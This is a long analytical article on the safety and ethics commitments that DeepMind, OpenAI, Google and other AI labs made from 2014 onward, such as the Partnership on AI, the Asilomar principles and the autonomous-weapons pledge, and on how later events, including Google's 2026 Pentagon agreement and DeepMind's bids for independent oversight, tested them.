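# Safety and Ethics Commitments at DeepMind, OpenAI and Other Leading AI Labs: What Was Promised in the Late 2010s and What Became of It

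## What AI labs promised between 2014 and 2019

Between 2014 and 2019, the companies leading artificial intelligence (AI) research made public or contractual commitments about what they would and would not do with the technology. They published principles, set up ethics boards and research units, pledged not to work on certain weapons and, in one case, promised to stop competing with a rival under certain conditions. Almost all of these commitments were voluntary. Data-protection and product-safety law applied to AI as it did to other software, but hardly any law dealt specifically with AI, so many of the questions that worried people were governed only by the companies' own commitments.

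### The labs, and why they began to promise

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for £400 million, according to The Guardian. Google kept DeepMind separate from its existing research group, Google Brain, until April 2023, when it merged the two as Google DeepMind. OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledged donations. Both DeepMind and OpenAI openly aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Microsoft and Facebook (Meta since 2021) also had large research divisions, and could use the results in their enormous existing businesses. IBM and Amazon matter here mostly because they co-founded a joint body. Former OpenAI staff founded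 Anthropic in 2021, after the period this section covers.

The promises followed a run of technical successes in deep learning, a method in which layered networks of simple computing units learn patterns from examples. *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* (Parloff, 2016) credited deep learning with big advances in translation, speech recognition and computer vision, and reported that investors had put more than $7.5 billion into AI start-ups since 2011, over $6 billion of it since 2014. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, and the news reached people who had never heard of deep learning.

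AI's success led people to take an older worry about it more seriously. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI far cleverer than people could destroy humanity by pursuing a simple goal and disregarding everything else. That year Musk called AI the biggest threat to human existence (The Next Web, *Google, Facebook and Microsoft team up to clear the air about AI*, 2016). Other fears concerned systems already in use. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), listed those prominent in journals and newspapers at the time: that AI would take jobs, that malicious people would misuse it, that nobody would answer for its decisions and that it would spread bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues had shown in 2016 that software trained on news articles completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".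 In March 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, and trust in technology companies fell further.

Reputation was one motive for the promises. When the big companies founded their joint body in 2016, Amazon's representative said one of its purposes was to improve "customer trust", and Parloff judged that it was at least partly an attempt to defuse public concern. But reputation can't have been the only motive. DeepMind obtained its ethics board in private negotiations with Google, and the public learned of the board only through a leak, whereas a company that wanted only good publicity would have announced it.

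### Five kinds of commitment

A principle states an aim or value without settling what must happen in a given case. A use ban rules out building or supplying AI for a named purpose. Google's AI Principles, published in June 2018, contained both. DeepMind accepted a use ban in July 2018, when it signed a joint pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. An oversight body is a group that monitors a company's work. The earliest example here is the ethics board that Google agreed to when it bought DeepMind in January 2014. Microsoft later set up an internal ethics committee.

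Pledges about conduct in a race to AGI are rarer. The best known is the stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's Charter of April 2018, under which OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to AGI first and start helping it. Finally, a company can fund research, as DeepMind did in October 2017 when it opened a unit called DeepMind Ethics and Society to study the social effects of AI. AFP's *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence* (2017) quotes a blog post by the unit's leaders, Verity Harding and Sean Legassick, who wrote that AI should stay "under meaningful human control". They added that it would take rigorous research to understand what this meant in practice, so part of the unit's job was to work out what one of the company's own principles required.

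The main reason to distinguish these kinds of commitment is that they fail in different ways. A company can interpret a principle loosely, narrow or delete a ban, leave a board without real work, or cut a programme's budget. The situation covered by a race pledge may never arise, or may arise without anyone agreeing that it has.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind and agrees to an ethics board |
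| December 2015 | OpenAI starts as a non-profit |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go |
| June 2016 | An outside panel on DeepMind's health work meets for the first time |
| September 2016 | Five technology companies, with DeepMind, announce the Partnership on AI |
| January 2017 | Researchers and industry leaders agree the Asilomar AI Principles |
| October 2017 | DeepMind opens DeepMind Ethics and Society |
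| April 2018 | OpenAI publishes its Charter |
| June 2018 | Google publishes its AI Principles |
| July 2018 | DeepMind and its founders join a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons |
| March 2019 | OpenAI creates a for-profit arm; Google announces an outside AI council, which it dissolves in April |

Companies made most of these commitments individually, but three were shared, and these indicate what competitors and their critics could agree on.

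### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced a non-profit called the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society. *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (Suleyman, 2016) presented it as a new model of "open collaboration and accountability". DeepMind took a leading part. Suleyman was interim co-chair with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and someone from DeepMind took Google's seat on the ten-member board. Each of the other four companies also had a seat, and the rest were to go to people from universities and non-profits. The founders pledged an undisclosed sum over several years to the organisation, which they wanted to be "fiercely independent", according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*.

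Members of the Partnership on AI endorsed its eight *Tenets*. Most of the verbs are weak. Members "seek to ensure" that AI benefits as many people as possible, "strive" for a culture of cooperation, and "endeavor to uphold" the list as a whole. The fourth tenet states a belief that AI research should be accountable to a broad range of stakeholders, but gives them no way to hold anyone to account. The strongest commitment is in the sixth, where members undertake to work towards opposing AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. This is close to a ban on such uses, although each member decides what counts as a violation.

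The Partnership had no power to enforce any of it, and its founders never wanted that power. It did not intend to lobby governments either. When asked about policing the industry, the group told The Verge, "We're really not here to serve those kinds of ...", a remark that The Next Web repeated. Its members were meant to learn from one another what was working and what was not. It is therefore fairer to judge the Partnership by whether these exchanges changed what its members did than by whether it disciplined them.

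The Guardian remarked in early 2017 that the Partnership on AI hadn't done much yet. Apple joined that year, and the members held their first full meeting in Berlin. *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (2018), which the Partnership's executive director gave to a congressional subcommittee that April, described working groups on labour, on safety-critical uses such as medicine and transport, and on fairness and transparency. Each group had one chair from a company and one from a non-profit, and the board had equal numbers from both. Silicon Republic's *Baidu becomes first Chinese company to join US-led AI ethics group* reported that the Partnership had more than 70 members by October 2018, when the search company Baidu became the first from mainland China. Baidu left in June 2020. Lyons, quoted in Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020), said the company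 gave a weaker financial outlook as its reason.

A more damaging departure came in October 2020, when the digital-rights group Access Now resigned after about a year. It wrote that it did not find that the Partnership had "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", or led them to consult civil society systematically. This is a member's own account of whether the Partnership influenced companies, but Access Now also had another reason to leave. It wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition for mass surveillance, and it acknowledged that a body with such mixed membership could never adopt that position. It might well have resigned even if the Partnership had been more effective.

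The evidence against Access Now's verdict is mostly later and comes from the Partnership on AI itself. *Progress Through Partnership*, its tenth-anniversary timeline, records that DeepMind adopted the Partnership's recommendations on data-enrichment work (the labelling and cleaning of data by paid workers) in 2022. Meta cited the Partnership's norms on publishing research when it released the language model OPT-175B that year. By 2024, sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, had reported on how they applied its framework for synthetic media (AI-generated images, sound and video). The Partnership also launched a public database of AI failures in 2020, which now holds more than 1,000 reports. So Access Now's verdict on the first four years probably does not hold for all ten. But these practices are narrow, and the timeline does not record any member giving up a product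 or a contract because of the tenets.

The Partnership on AI is still growing, with 13 new partners in 2025 according to its *Annual Report 2025*. It has also dropped some of its early distance from politics, holding policy forums since 2023 and contributing to the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. In 2026 it announced a public tracker, in which organisations will enter their own actions, and an annual progress report, which will assess whether those actions had results. It said the field now needs "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept". A working group drawn partly from outside the membership will guide the report.

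### The Asilomar AI Principles

The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought academics and industry leaders there to see whether the field had a shared vision. The Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure. The organisers collected opinions from existing reports, condensed them into a draft list and surveyed the participants before the meeting. At the meeting, small groups rewrote the list, sometimes producing rival versions of one principle, and then everyone stated their support or opposition for each version. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants.

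A threshold that high favours sentences that people can accept for different reasons, as the signatories' comments show. One principle is that, since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Two of the signatories, both computer scientists, interpreted it differently. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it as a scientist but disliked the hint that superhuman AI was near, which Weld thought a distraction from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as it possibly can, and to prepare for that.

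The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contain five items on research, thirteen on ethics and values and five on longer-term issues. Several cover matters that most corporate lists left out. Under the principles, teams building AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards", and systems that improve or copy themselves must be under "strict safety and control measures". Developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, not of one state or organisation. The principles do not detail how to meet these requirements. The principle on cooperation, for example, does not specify who should approach whom, what they should share, or what a team should do when its competitor refuses.

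More than 800 people, including Hassabis, Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, had signed the principles when GeekWire covered them, and the total has since reached 5,720. Hassabis signed as an individual, which publicly tied the head of DeepMind to the principles but did not make them company policy.

### The 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons

The eighteenth of the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles was to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Eighteen months later, the institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) turned this into something much closer to a promise. It opens with the principle that the decision to kill "should never be delegated to a machine" and supports it with a moral and a practical argument. The moral argument is that machines would take lives for which other people, or nobody, would be culpable. The practical argument is that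 such weapons would make killing much less risky and difficult, and harder to trace, and that one group acting alone could start an arms race that no existing institution could manage.

Signatories called on governments to pass laws against these weapons and, because such laws did not exist, promised that they would "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them. The pledge was announced in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) defined the weapons as ones that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. This definition excluded the human-controlled drones then in use and autonomous systems that only defend against other weapons, so a company could sign and still do a good deal of military work.

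More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge by the time it was announced. DeepMind signed as an organisation, and all three of its founders signed personally, according to WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons*. Musk and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio also signed. The organisations Conn named do not include Google, Microsoft, Facebook or OpenAI. Google's absence matters most, because its subsidiary DeepMind had made a commitment on a question that Google, which had military customers, might see differently.

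Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, praised AI leaders for "shifting from talk to action" where politicians had failed. In September 2026, the institute reported, ministers and UN officials were still urging states to begin negotiating a treaty, so the pledge has served as a substitute for law for eight years.

### What 84 guidelines had in common

By 2019 there were enough documents of this sort for Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, at ETH Zurich, to study whether the world was converging on one idea of ethical AI. They collected 84, of which 88% dated from after 2016. Four web pages that list such guidelines yielded 27 after duplicates were removed, Google searches yielded 28, and following up references yielded 17. The other 12 turned up before the researchers stopped looking on 23 April 2019. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, attaching 3,457 labels, and two researchers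 sorted the 1,180 labels about ethical principles into eleven groups.

Companies had issued 19 of the documents, slightly more than government agencies. The sample includes DeepMind Ethics and Society's principles, OpenAI's Charter, Google's AI Principles, Microsoft's principles, the Asilomar list and the Partnership's tenets. Neither Facebook nor Amazon has its own document in the sample. The sample leans towards rich countries, with 20 documents from the United States, 14 from the United Kingdom and none from any single African or South American country. The method may explain some of this, because the researchers read only English, German, French, Italian and Greek.

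No principle appeared in all 84 documents, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). The rest were doing good (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6). None of the eleven groups is about AGI or a race to build it. The labs that made promises on that subject were well outside the mainstream of AI ethics and had few models to copy.

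Jobin and colleagues found that documents naming the same principle differed on what it meant, why it mattered, whom or what it applied to, and how to carry it out. On transparency, some issuers wanted companies to disclose source code, others the limits of a system, and others how it used data. Data-protection offices and non-profits mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical fixes, which a company can apply without giving outsiders access. Companies also wrote much less about discrimination than about fairness and bias, and tended to describe the benefits of AI as benefits to customers.

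Some recommendations conflict. Collecting larger and more varied data may reduce bias, but it makes it harder to give people more control over their data. Jobin and colleagues found no clarity about which principle should take priority when they conflict, who should enforce the principles, or how an organisation could comply. The study shows that two companies could publish nearly identical lists of principles and owe the public quite different things. It did not try to establish whether anyone kept those principles, which counting them can't show.

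### Six questions to ask of any commitment

To find out what a company owes under a particular promise, it helps to put the same questions to each one:

1. What triggers it?
2. What action does it require?
3. Who decides whether it applies?
4. Who outside the company can check?
5. What does breaking it cost?
6. How can the company change it?

The main principle of the 2018 weapons pledge is that no one should let a machine decide to kill. It is a good test case because it is very clear and DeepMind signed the pledge.

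The pledge applies when a machine makes the decision, and it describes the weapons it covers as those that select and attack targets "without human intervention". If an officer approves fifty targets an hour from a list drawn up by software, that approval, however hasty, may be enough to take the weapon outside the pledge. The pledge also does not define "support", although a lab is more likely to supply general-purpose software than to build a weapon. Selling image recognition to an arms manufacturer might or might not count as support.

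The principle alone requires no action. The undertaking that follows it requires signatories to abstain, which is more than most principles of the time required. It does not require them to screen customers, put conditions in contracts or find out what happens to their technology after a sale.

Each signatory decides for itself whether a project falls under the pledge. This is awkward for DeepMind because Google, which was not named in the announcement, could use DeepMind's research in products for its own customers. The pledge provides for no reports or inspections, and outsiders have no right to check compliance. Military contracts are often secret, so outsiders depend on journalists and on employees who are willing to talk.

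The pledge sets no penalty for a breach. Its organisers relied on stigma, which is why Tegmark compared the weapons to bioweapons. Stigma can harm a lab that competes for researchers with strong feelings about war, but only if the breach becomes public. The pledge also has no expiry date, notice period or withdrawal procedure, so a signatory that changed its mind would have no duty under it to tell anyone.

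## Four views of what the promises were worth

By the summer of 2026 Google had deleted its published ban on building AI for weapons and signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its models on classified networks, and Demis Hassabis had given up daily control of Google DeepMind. People who had written the early promises, relied on them or never believed in them drew different lessons. Company leaders say the promises developed into working procedures. A group of academics had argued since 2018 that they were mostly a way to avoid regulation. Some of Google DeepMind's own researchers think the promises were sincere but that commercial and political pressure weakened them. Hassabis has come to think that written safeguards were never likely to work, and that safety depends on responsible people having influence over a company's decisions.

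### The companies' view: a first draft

Anyone writing AI principles in early 2018 had to guess what the principles would apply to. ChatGPT was more than four years away, and hardly anyone outside research used a language model. In the companies' view, the first attempt was unlikely to be right, and refusing to revise it would have been stubborn rather than principled.

For example, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* in February 2023 that its original thinking about openness had been wrong. It had once meant to release almost everything, and now thought it should find safe ways to share access to its systems and their benefits. Another example is Microsoft, which published six broad principles in 2018 and by 2022 had turned them into a standard with specific requirements for its product teams. When it published the standard, it also announced that it would retire software that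 claimed to infer people's emotions from their faces, a case that the six principles alone would not have settled.

Hassabis made the argument for Google in an interview after the company removed its bans in February 2025. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), by Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at the lab until June 2026, quotes the interview at length. Hassabis said that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted any more, so the company needed to work with governments. He did not think this changed the principles. He said the fundamental thing had always been to weigh whether the benefits "substantially outweigh the risk of harm", and that Google still had to respect international law and human rights.

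A review procedure can also stop a project that no published ban covers. In February 2026, a year after deleting its weapons ban, Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Google gave a lack of resources as its official reason, but Bloomberg saw records indicating that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Even Turner, who had resigned in protest at Google's military work, took this as a sign that the review is sometimes effective.

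Turner has two objections to Hassabis's argument. The first is that a principle has to be fixed before a hard case arrives, because once it does, people can find reasons to make an exception. A company that promises only to weigh benefits against harms can hardly break its promise, because it can always say that it weighed them. The second is that Google doesn't know which uses it is supposed to weigh, because its agreement with the Pentagon covers "any lawful government purpose" on networks that Google can't see into.

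A company that has learned something should be able to say what experience taught it. OpenAI could do this on openness, although the new policy also suited a business that sells access to its models. Hassabis justified dropping the weapons ban by saying that the world had changed. He didn't say that the ban had turned out to be a mistake or had done any harm. A changed world may be a good reason to change a policy, but it isn't the learning from experience that the companies' view depends on.

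### The ethics-washing view: trust without change

Ethics washing is the charge that a company uses talk of ethics to gain trust or avoid regulation without changing its conduct. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) made an early version of this charge, arguing that companies and governments often treated ethics as an easy alternative to regulation. Ben Wagner thought that this put fundamental rights at risk and undervalued ethics itself.

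DataEthics' *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation* quotes one of Wagner's examples, a 2018 conference panel where a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind had by then received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. According to Wagner, the team member blamed the British government for that. This is one critic's recollection of one panel, but it illustrates well how a company's representative can promote its ethics while declining responsibility for an actual breach.

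Rodrigo Ochigame gave the charge a political explanation in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). A government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require modest technical adjustments to it, or restrict or ban it. Ochigame argued that the industry promoted the first two to prevent the third. His main example was facial recognition, which San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, all banned in 2019. Microsoft meanwhile lobbied, notably in Washington state, for milder laws requiring measures such as tests for bias. Big companies might prefer a mild law to none, since they can afford specialist compliance teams more easily than small competitors.

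This argument fits the 84 guidelines that Jobin and colleagues studied, in which companies mostly proposed technical fixes and others proposed audits. Ochigame also thought that universities had lent the industry their authority. The first director of a joint MIT and Harvard fund for AI ethics had previously led Google's public policy on AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made a similar complaint in Europe, saying in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) that technology firms were paying for academic research to create an illusion of action and so stall real regulation.

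Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher at Oxford, reached a similar conclusion in 2019 without discussing motives. *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* compared AI with medicine, where ethical principles do seem to affect behaviour. Doctors share an aim with their patients and owe them duties that override an employer's interests. They also have a long professional history, tested ways to turn principles into decisions, and professional bodies that can bar them from practising. AI developers had none of this. An engineer who thinks a product breaks the company's principles has no licence to protect and no professional body to appeal to. If Mittelstadt is right, the principles would have had little effect even if every executive who signed them had been sincere.

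Some of the replies came from the critics themselves. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) agrees that companies had used the word "ethics" to promote deregulation and self-regulation, but warns that the backlash had become "ethics bashing", which trivialises moral philosophy because companies have misused its vocabulary. Ochigame conceded that some of the research was useful and nuanced, especially in the humanities and social sciences. Wagner later co-wrote *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation* (Delacroix and Wagner, 2021), about how the two approaches could help each other. Ethics can guide conduct that the law does not yet cover, and people who want a law first need to argue about what is wrong.

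The factual side of the charge is harder to sustain in full, because some promises affected money. Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract in 2018, a decision Turner attributes to the AI Principles. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to depend on Google, because it had abandoned another military contract in 2018 after its employees protested. Those officials evidently didn't think the withdrawal was an empty gesture, although they were worried about the employees rather than the document. The deletion of the ban in 2025 is also slightly hard to explain on the ethics-washing view, because if the ban had never restricted anything, Google could have kept it and avoided bad publicity.

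The claim about delay is almost impossible to test. Hardly any government was about to pass a general AI law in 2018, so we can't tell how much sooner one would have come without the principles. The four cities, at least, passed their bans when the industry was most enthusiastic about ethics.

### The erosion view: sincere promises under pressure

Turner assumes that DeepMind's founders meant what they said. By Hassabis's account, they sold the company to Google on the condition that nobody would use its technology for military or intelligence purposes, and in 2018 they signed the pledge against autonomous weapons. Turner regards what followed as a failed experiment in corporate governance.

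Rivalry was one of several sources of pressure. About five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hassabis told the biographer Sebastian Mallaby that this was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn". Another source was Google's ownership of DeepMind, because Google had interests that DeepMind lacked. In March 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow all lawful uses of their models, Turner wrote a memo for senior colleagues predicting that Google would agree. Turner cited Google's large share of government contracts, its exposure to antitrust cases and its record of complying when less was at stake. Senior managers, who knew the leadership better than Turner did, said not to worry because the leadership cared about these issues too and would not sign such a deal. In late April, the press reported that Google had signed. Because Turner made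 the forecast beforehand, it counts for more than an explanation made afterwards would.

The agreement does say that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. Andreas Kirsch, another research scientist at Google DeepMind, called these restrictions "meaningless weasel words", according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026).

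The erosion view also explains why some promises held for a while. In 2018 Google's researchers were hard to replace and the company was afraid of losing them. Former and current employees told Fortune (2026) that cost-cutting, spending on AI and layoffs across the industry had since weakened their bargaining power. One DeepMind researcher said this power had never been very direct, and that staff would point out a problem and try to make a controversial project so much trouble that it was no longer worth continuing. In May 2026 a group in London began trying to unionise to regain some of that power, and the researcher hoped a union might win a seat in the ethics review or even on the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Nolan reported in August that Google had declined to recognise the union voluntarily but had offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

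In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner concludes that a company's good intentions need outside safeguards to last. Turner calls for binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve and, eventually, legislation.

Anthropic is the obvious counterexample to this view. The Pentagon wanted it to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's company xAI all signed agreements for classified use. Anthropic's refusal shows that a lab can keep a promise under very heavy pressure. Turner accepts this and claims only that society can't count on it. A reader who commented on *Why I left Google DeepMind* suggested that Anthropic held firm because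 of its legal form, which commits it to a mission and gives a small group of independent trustees the final say. If so, a company's internal structure can be enough, and Turner asks for more outside force than necessary. But this is one dispute at one company, and Anthropic's leaders may simply have cared more.

The remedy has a weakness too, because the American government, which put the strongest pressure on Google in 2026, would also have to write and enforce any American law. A law against selling AI for autonomous weapons would require the state to restrict its own military. Turner, who calls Congress "a potted plant in the corner", doesn't expect this soon. One company's refusal wouldn't have deprived the Pentagon of the technology either, since xAI would have supplied it anyway. Turner hoped that if Google had shown some independence earlier, it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI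 and Anthropic, which is plausible, though nobody tried it.

### The personal-trust view: a seat at the table

Hassabis says that he and DeepMind's other founders once wanted what Turner wants, safety that was "trustless", meaning that it would work whoever was in charge. They spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure to provide it, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused. In Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which Turner quotes, Hassabis explains why he no longer much regrets that outcome.

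He has two arguments against written safeguards. The first is that you can negotiate a safety charter, but "it's not realistic to create bright‑line principles years in advance", because you will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. The second is that a governance board would probably make the wrong choice in a crisis. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and he was back within days, which suggests that boards are weaker than they look on paper.

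So Hassabis decided to work more closely with Google and earn its trust. A trusted insider can help decide safety issues when they come up, and gains credibility with each joint success. Hassabis called the change growing up, and thought his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had perhaps changed in the same way. That would be a large change for Suleyman, who by Mallaby's account had been the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board.

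This view deserves to be taken seriously, because most decisions in a company never reach a board, and an executive whom colleagues trust hears about them early. Outsiders mostly see the cases where such influence failed, since a project that someone talks a colleague out of never becomes news. Turner concedes that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse than the agreement Google signed.

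Bright lines do end up in the wrong places, but this is an argument for moving them through a good procedure, with notice and reasons, rather than for having no lines. The objection also fits the weapons ban poorly, because the founders foresaw in 2014 that a military customer might want AI without restrictions and made the rule for that case.

Turner answers the argument that boards give way in a crisis by saying that an executive with a seat at the table faces the same crisis with less transparency and worse incentives. Executives own shares, they like their colleagues, and they want to believe that their presence matters. Turner also asks what a seat at the table has achieved, and the events of spring 2026 are not encouraging. Turner sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight of military work. Hassabis passed it to two senior policy staff for evaluation, and they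 never gave Turner a verdict. Turner admits there may have been a legitimate reason for this. But the final agreement contained no binding concession to the employees who had objected, and Turner considered its terms weaker than OpenAI's.

Hassabis changed jobs on 5 August 2026. He and Pichai told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would hand over daily operations and become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's former chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai. Axios reported in *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) that many people had regarded Hassabis as a good steward for increasingly powerful AI, and that some employees read his successor's lesser title as a further loss of influence for the lab. An engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis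 for some time. Google disputes that power is moving to its Californian headquarters, and says the lab will keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

Hassabis may keep a good deal of influence. He says he will work closely with Pichai on AGI, and Kavukcuoglu, who has been at DeepMind for 13 years, may have the same priorities. But the public can't check either of these, and a successor doesn't inherit the standing Hassabis built up over a decade. An employer can also reassign an executive much more easily than it can break a contract.

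Turner's own proposal shared some of this weakness. Everything else in it depended on one person, Google's chief scientist, then Jeff Dean, who would have had the power to appoint a seven-member review body. Dean left in August 2026 to start a company. But the written parts of the scheme would have survived his departure. A yearly report to all AI staff would have disclosed any time management overrode the review body, and nobody could have dissolved the body without advance notice. Such rules still need decent people to run them, but they make it harder for the next person to change course unnoticed.

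Hassabis himself doesn't seem to think trust is enough for the whole industry. According to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a commentary on his 2026 proposals, he wants a standards body for frontier AI within the American government, modelled on FINRA, which regulates the country's stockbrokers. The two opinions are compatible, since a national body would bind competitors he can't influence. But it is hard to see why rules that are unrealistic for one company should work for all of them, unless it is because an outside body can enforce them.

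### What each view predicts

Some of the four views are compatible. One department can mean a promise sincerely while another uses it for publicity, and Mittelstadt's argument supports Turner's view nearly as well as Wagner's. But the views lead to different expectations about what happened after 2019.

| View | What we should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' view | Later documents are more specific, and companies can say what experience taught them | Revisions mostly loosen limits, and do so when a new customer appears |
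| Ethics-washing view | Promises cost little, and companies resist binding rules while praising ethics | A company gives up serious money because of a promise |
| Erosion view | Promises hold at first, then fail as owners, investors, rivals or governments press harder | A lab keeps a costly promise for years with nothing outside it compelling it to |
| Personal-trust view | Conduct depends on who has authority, whatever the documents say | Trusted leaders are in place and their company behaves like the others |

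The disagreement comes down to six points of fact:

- Was independent control of a lab ever possible? Hassabis came to think it very difficult in practice. Turner stresses that Pichai refused it, so that nobody found out.
- Did any company keep a promise once it became expensive? Google in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026 are the leading candidates, and both had staff who felt strongly about the issue.
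- Could ethics staff and internal reviews stop anything? The drone contest suggests that they sometimes could, while the Pentagon agreement, signed about two months after Google withdrew from the contest, suggests that they couldn't stop what the leadership badly wanted.
- Did safety research keep its people and its computing power? This matters most to the companies' view, because a lab that has turned its principles into practice should be paying for the practice.
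- Are the newer documents firmer than the old ones? Longer documents would not be enough. They would have to require a definite action in a definite case, and be harder to rewrite when that case arrives.
- Can anyone outside a company enforce its commitments? Ochigame and Turner both want the law to do this, although Ochigame thinks the companies never intended to restrain themselves and Turner thinks that some of them tried.

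## DeepMind's search for independent oversight, and two outside panels

Outsiders have real power over a company's AI if they can block the company's plans and the company can't dismiss them for it. DeepMind spent years trying to get Google to accept this kind of oversight. During that time, DeepMind appointed an outside panel for its health work, which lasted less than three years, and Google appointed one to advise it on AI in general, which lasted little more than a week.

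### What Google agreed to in 2014

DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company. By most accounts, they used it to get Google to agree to an ethics board, a contract about who would control AGI, and a ban on military and surveillance use. Neither company has published the text of these agreements, so we depend on the people who have described them.

Hassabis himself has said there was a bar on military use, which is good evidence that the founders asked for the condition and thought they had got it. But we don't know its wording, or whether it covered only DeepMind's own work or also anything Google might later build from it. In 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. Outsiders can't tell whether the bar had lapsed by then, whether it never covered those models, or whether Google broke it.

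The ethics board was a well-known part of the deal, but The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) pointed out that its nature, scope and membership had always been unclear. Google and DeepMind never published the members' names.

The evidence for the contract is even thinner. One anonymous person familiar with the deal told 1843, a magazine from The Economist, that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. According to 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, which summarised the magazine's account, the agreement stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave the ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. The source said the agreement was far more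 than a cosmetic concession and gave DeepMind solid legal backing. All three founders were rumoured to be on the board.

Even if the source was right on every point, the agreement had large gaps. The board's main power would begin only when AGI existed, and there is no agreed test for AGI. In the meantime Google could use DeepMind's ordinary research, and did so to save battery power on Android phones and electricity in its data centres. If the founders sat on the board, some of its members were Google's own employees. Since DeepMind merged with Google Brain in 2023, it is also hard to say which AGI would count as DeepMind's.

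These gaps mattered less when AGI seemed remote. But *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Hassabis had told staff in August that he believed AGI was close. Neither company has said publicly whether the agreement is still in force.

### The talks with Google

The founders must have thought the 2014 terms were inadequate, because they soon began asking for more. We know about the talks from press reports and from Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, which drew on people who took part.

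An early attempt at outside oversight failed in August 2015 during a meeting at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk probably looked like a natural overseer because he had invested in DeepMind and was openly afraid of what AI might do. Four months later he was co-chair of OpenAI, a direct competitor.

The founders next made a more formal plan for DeepMind to have a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company, Alphabet, and three from outside both. If each company's members voted together, either side would have needed two of the three independent members to win a vote, so Alphabet could have lost a vote about a company it owned and funded. The independent members would have had real power, although a lot would have depended on who chose them and who could replace them.

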